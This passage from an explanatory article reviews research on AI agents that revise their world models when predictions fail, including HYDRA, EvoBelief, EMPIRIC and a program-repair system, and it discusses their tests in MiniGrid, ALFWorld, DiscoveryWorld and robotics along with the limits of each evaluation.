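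Recovery did not depend directly on accurate detection. Some agents kept doing well without adapting, because the change didn't affect the way they worked. Being able to describe the change didn't significantly help agents adapt either. This result seems to conflict with the terminal experiments, where agents that diagnosed an obstacle were more likely to pass. One possible reason is that SAIL-ON agents had to classify each change using a vocabulary agreed with the testers, and a category such as "an interaction between objects" may not give an agent enough information to adapt.

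### Repairing one part of a model

*A Domain-Independent Agent Architecture for Adaptive Operation in Evolving Open Worlds* (Mohan, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent called HYDRA that plans with a model written out in separate parts. In Angry Birds, one part describes how a bird flies after leaving the slingshot, and another describes what happens when it hits a block.

HYDRA monitors what it sees, how the game's state changes and how well it is doing. If these differ enough from what it expects, it searches through possible changes to its model and tries to identify the part that needs revising. If gravity became stronger, for example, the birds would land short of the predicted spot, and HYDRA could look for a value of gravity that fitted their flight. An ordinary planner would take the landing spot into account but plan again with the old gravity, so its next prediction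 would be wrong too. Chu and colleagues use this distinction to define their highest level of world modelling, in which an agent revises its model because planning again can't remove the errors.

In tests on Angry Birds, a harder version of the pole-balancing task and a Minecraft task, HYDRA adapted to certain types of change quickly and with few interactions. People can read its repairs because each one is an edit to a named part of the model. *Heuristic Search For Physics-Based Problems* (2023) reports a separate test in which HYDRA beat other Angry Birds agents, including a program that had won the annual competition from 2016 to 2018, on all the simple levels. That test measured planning, so it is not evidence that HYDRA can repair a wrong model.

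HYDRA's planner assumes a value for gravity, which its repair module can adjust. The designers decide which parts of the model are adjustable. Mohan and colleagues point out that the possible changes are infinite, and they advise designers to model as many relevant aspects of the world as they can.

### How EvoBelief promotes and retires rules

In a more recent system, the agent writes the parts of the model itself. *EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives a language-model agent a separate store of rules about its environment, which starts empty. Only the rules change and the agent's weights stay fixed, whereas Singh and colleagues trained a network to adapt by changing its weights.

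Each rule has the form "under condition C, action A leads to result Y". In ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, one rule was that if the agent is holding an object and standing at the open fridge, cooling the object with the fridge makes it cool. EvoBelief formed this rule while handling bread and confirmed it with lettuce. When it then had to cool a mug, it walked to the fridge first and finished the task in ten decisions. The same agent without learned rules tried to cool the mug from across the kitchen and never recovered.

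A result that contradicts the prediction the agent made before acting can trigger a new hypothesis, and so can a gap in the agent's knowledge that matters for its next decision.

An agent can't test a rule against the event it wrote the rule to explain. Suppose a chemical breaks down when the agent heats it to 100 °C. The temperature, the heating time or the container could be responsible, and the agent can write a rule for each. All three rules fit the event, so the agent can distinguish them only with a new observation.

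New evidence about a rule can come from ordinary work or from an experiment. Before an experiment, EvoBelief specifies which results would support the rule and which would refute it. It runs the experiment only if different results would lead to different next actions. If the rule's condition does not hold during the test, or the agent can't see the result, the test counts neither for nor against the rule.

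| Status of a rule | Evidence | How the agent may use it |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | Not yet enough independent support | Only as a reason for an experiment |
| Validated | Support from at least two episodes and two different sets of objects | To predict and plan in the kinds of situation where it has support |
| Narrowed | A counterexample, but enough support in a smaller range of situations | To predict and plan in that smaller range |
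| Demoted | Too little support left after a counterexample | Not for planning, though new support can restore it |
| Retired | Repeated counterexamples and no support left | Not at all |

At least one of the observations supporting a rule must also be independent of any decision that the rule influenced. If a task is one long episode, the rule must instead pass a single test of a prediction fixed in advance.

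### One rule and a silent change of keys

Wang and colleagues tested model revision in MiniGrid, a simple grid world. The agent has 24 steps to open a locked door and lift a box in the next room. Of the three keys, the red one matches the door but never works. The blue key works for the first 20 episodes and the green key for the next 20, and nobody tells the agent about the switch.

In one run, the rule about the door developed as follows:

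1. In episode 5, an experiment validated the rule that using the door while holding the blue key opens it. The rule ignored whether the door was locked, and EvoBelief retired it within three decisions.
2. In episode 6, another experiment validated a replacement that required the door to be locked and also took account of where the other keys were. The agent relied on this rule until episode 20.
3. The rule failed at the first decision of episodes 21 and 22. After failures in two separate episodes, EvoBelief discarded the evidence from before the switch.
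4. The agent succeeded again in episode 24, using experiments and the language model's own suggestions.
5. In episode 26, an experiment validated a rule for the green key, and the agent used it for the rest of the run.

Two failures are enough here because the same action in the same situation always has the same result. In a world with random outcomes, a useful rule that worked 90% of the time would have a 61% chance of failing at least twice in 20 uses. Wang and colleagues accept that such a world would require statistical tests instead of fixed counts.

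The main tests also had a second hidden rule. In one version, the agent could lift the box only when the door was shut and its hands were empty. In the other, the key only unlocked the door, and the agent had to put the key down and use the door again to open it. On layouts not used to develop the system, EvoBelief succeeded in 69.6% of episodes, compared with 1.3% for the same agent with a fixed model.

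| Test | Fixed model: before switch | After | EvoBelief: before switch | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New layouts | 2.5% | 0% | 63.3% | 75.8% |
| New layouts, with colours and rooms renamed | 10.0% | 4.2% | 74.2% | 87.5% |
| Simpler task, without the second hidden rule | 48.3% | 50.0% | 83.3% | 78.3% |

The switch does not explain most of the gap between 69.6% and 1.3%, because the fixed model hardly ever succeeded before it either. The team designed the second hidden rule to contradict what a language model would predict, and the step limit made the rule almost impossible to find by luck. The simpler task is a fairer comparison, and EvoBelief leads by about 30 percentage points there. The fixed model's results did not fall at the switch because it had never learned that the blue key worked. A better test of revision would freeze EvoBelief's own rules at episode 20 and measure how far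 its results fell.

### What happened without experiments or rules

Wang and colleagues also removed parts of the system. They used two sets of layouts, so the results are comparable only within each set.

| Layouts | Version of EvoBelief | Success |
|---|---|---|
| First set | Complete | 79.2% |
| First set | No experiments | 0.4% |
| First set | No learned rules | 0.4% |
| Second set | Complete | 69.6% |
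| Second set | Learns rules but never carries out plans based on them | 57.1% |
| Second set | Uses a rule after its first supporting observation | 68.3% |

Without experiments, the agent never collected enough independent evidence to validate the important rules. Experiments also directly advanced the task. In one episode, 12 of the agent's 14 decisions were experimental steps, including picking up the right key and opening the door, and they left it one move from being able to lift the box. This explains how an agent that never acted on its rules could still succeed 57.1% of the time.

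Wang and colleagues report that requiring more evidence before using a rule made almost no difference, and they point out that nothing in MiniGrid happens by chance. The case for this requirement therefore rests on general reasoning about evidence, not on these results.

Experiments also took steps away from the task, about four of the 24 per episode on average in the first set of layouts. But they saved at least as many steps later, because an agent that knew the rules needed fewer to complete the task.

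### Finding a law in a simulated laboratory

In DiscoveryWorld, a set of simulated scientific problems, the agent has to discover rules that a language model could not already know. One task, Reactor Lab, requires it to tune a reactor to within 2 hertz of the right frequency. That frequency depends on a property of a crystal, but the agent doesn't know which property or the formula.

EvoBelief measured several crystals, fitted rival formulas and predicted the frequency for a crystal it had not yet tried. In one case the best formula was

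frequency = 105.99 × spectrometer reading + 98.23

For a reading of 16.28, the formula gives about 1,824 hertz, and the reactor started at 1,824. EvoBelief then used the formula to tune the target reactor.

EvoBelief completed 10 of 12 tasks at the normal level and 7 of 12 at the harder level, where the formulas were quadratic. Three other agents completed none. EvoBelief had code for fitting formulas to measurements, so some of its advantage may come from curve fitting rather than from the way it promotes and retires rules. It could also use up to 208 of its 320 actions for experiments, which is generous for a task that consists largely of finding a formula.

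In a second set of tasks, the agent had to work out which nutrients make a seed grow. EvoBelief completed 75% of the normal tasks and 83% of the harder ones, compared with 50% and 75% for the best other agent. There were only 12 tasks at each level, so these differences could be due to chance.

An early version had completed none of six such tasks, even though it found the right nutrient rule in every normal one. It failed partly because it retired a correct rule when nothing grew. Growth also requires a seed in the soil, and the agent couldn't see whether there was one. This is a small case of Duhem's problem, since the agent could not tell from the failed prediction whether the nutrient rule or the assumption about the seed was wrong. The agent's standard of evidence contained a false premise, which the researchers had to correct by changing the program so that a lack of growth counted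 as evidence only after the agent had planted a seed and waited long enough.

### A robot that edits its simulator

*EMPIRIC* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a richer model than a list of rules. It gives a robot planner a physics simulator that handles movement and contact but leaves out things like glue, wind and boiling water. A language model adds the missing mechanisms by writing code.

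In one task the robot has to build a bridge from glued blocks. Two blocks may come apart when the robot lifts them one time and hold together another time, even though they look exactly the same. If no setting of the simulator's parameters explains the difference, the agent can add a mechanism, such as a timer that joins blocks once they have touched for a certain time. It then estimates that time from its records. EMPIRIC therefore treats a missing mechanism and a badly estimated parameter as separate problems.

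The agent also states what it expects after each step of a plan, such as that two blocks are attached. If the observations make that expectation more likely false than true, the plan normally stops. The agent can then choose a new plan, collect more data, re-estimate the parameters or edit the program. In one run, noisy height measurements had created a false ridge in the simulator. The simulated ball got stuck on it, but the real ball had rolled 0.9 metres, so the agent removed the ridge.

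Liang and colleagues ran each agent five times in each of five simulated settings. A run counted as a success only if the agent solved every task in it.

| Agent | Successful runs out of 25 |
|---|---|
| EMPIRIC | 25 |
| Given the true mechanisms and parameters | 25 |
| EMPIRIC without its tool for estimating parameters | 20 |
| EMPIRIC without its support for handling uncertainty | 21 |
| No simulator supplied | 16 |
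| Given the scene and the physics engine's code | 14 |
| Writes its own simulator from scratch | 16 |

The two reduced versions of EMPIRIC had the most trouble with a task that involved releasing balloons to lift a box. A release can't be undone, and a balloon bursts if it hits the ceiling. All five of their failed runs ended with a burst balloon. In one run, the version without uncertainty support relied on a prediction that the box would leave 15 millimetres to spare, although earlier predictions had been off by more than that. The complete agent used its past errors to reject a release with a similarly small margin.

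These results are good evidence that it helps to start from a reliable simulator and keep track of uncertainty. They are weaker evidence that revising the model helps, because every version could change its first program, and the agents without a supplied simulator sometimes wrote their own models. EMPIRIC's extra thinking also took time that the official budget didn't count, since it covered only steps in the environment. Its median run lasted 107 minutes, compared with 64 for the agent without a supplied simulator.

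Liang and colleagues also tried EMPIRIC on a real robot with a fan and two dominoes. After two gusts, EMPIRIC predicted that a domino would slide 10.1 centimetres, give or take 2.3, and the domino slid 9.9. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one recorded run.

### Asking for a new program when predictions fail

In *Think Once, Act Fast* (Lai, Li and Liu, 2026), a fast model chooses actions, and a slower language model maintains a program that predicts the immediate result of each available action. If a result contradicts the program's prediction, the system shows the language model up to eight of the errors at the end of the episode and prompts it to write a new program.

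The new program first has to pass a test on about 150 recorded steps and all the steps of the latest episode. An initial program must be at least 60% accurate. A revision may be at most two percentage points less accurate than the program it replaces.

This test protects the agent from careless revisions, but it could also reject a correct one after the world changes. Suppose the old program predicts the first 150 recorded steps correctly, including 15 in which the blue key opens the door. Then the green key replaces the blue one, and the old program gets two of the next ten steps wrong. Its accuracy is still 158 out of 160, or 99%. A program that expects only the green key to work gets the latest ten steps right but the 15 blue-key steps wrong. It scores 145 out of 160, or 91%, so the system rejects it. The language model could avoid this by writing a program that takes recent results into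 account, which the system allows. The experiments did not test such a change in the world.

In one comparison on grid-world tasks, removing the world model lowered success from 64.0% to 37.3%. This shows that having a model helps, but not whether revising it does. GPT-6.1 Sol was the best language model at the tasks themselves, but not at improving the fast model. On the same tasks, it made only 10 attempts to improve the system, while two weaker language models made 49 and 67 attempts and got better results.

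Accuracy over all recorded steps is also an imperfect guide to whether a program leads to good plans. In *One Life to Learn* (2025), researchers instead ran two plans in both a learned model and the real environment, and checked whether the same plan did better in each. They concluded that their model was accurate enough for basic planning. But they tested only three scenarios, and a model that ranked plans at random would get all three right one time in eight.

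### Who chose the changes

SAIL-ON kept its changes secret from the people who built the agents, but Wang and colleagues designed both EvoBelief and the hidden rules in its MiniGrid test. They also wrote code for each set of tasks to turn observations into rules and experiments. Their tests with new layouts and renamed colours show that EvoBelief had not memorised particular rooms or words, but the kind of change stayed the same.

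EvoBelief's advantage was smaller when every agent had a memory of earlier episodes. On the ALFWorld household tasks, with that memory and GPT-5.4 as the language model, EvoBelief succeeded 76.9% of the time. WorldEvolver, another system that updates its world model as it works, succeeded 72.4%, and chance could explain the difference. Without the memory, EvoBelief led by 14 points.

Holder and colleagues note that the separation between builders and testers, which kept the changes secret, made SAIL-ON's results hard for outside reviewers to verify. They found no clear way to measure in advance how difficult a change would be, so recovery from one change is a poor guide to recovery from another.

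### Premises the agents could not revise

EvoBelief could replace a rule about the blue key with one about the green key, but it could not drop the assumption that a rule's condition describes the current episode. If the working key alternated from one episode to the next with no visible sign, a rule about either key would soon fail. The correct rule would be "use the key that did not work last time", but EvoBelief could not use that rule because it clears its description of the situation after every episode.

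Random variation also caused trouble. In five of the 24 Reactor Lab tasks, the important property was hidden in a radiation reading with a random background. EvoBelief did not validate a formula in any of these five.

EMPIRIC can write almost any mechanism as code, so it has fewer fixed premises. But it receives the layout of the scene, a list of each object's measurable features and the size of the measurement errors. It doesn't learn to extract new features from images. The program in Lai and colleagues' system looks only one step ahead and considers only actions from a supplied list.

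All three systems also take the goal as given and treat experiments as acceptable. Wang and colleagues suggest that experiments outside text-based worlds may need explicit risk limits or human approval.

An agent usually starts revising its model after a surprise, which an agent like the overconfident artist never gets. EvoBelief can also experiment when it recognises a gap in its knowledge, but the artist was too confident to recognise one.
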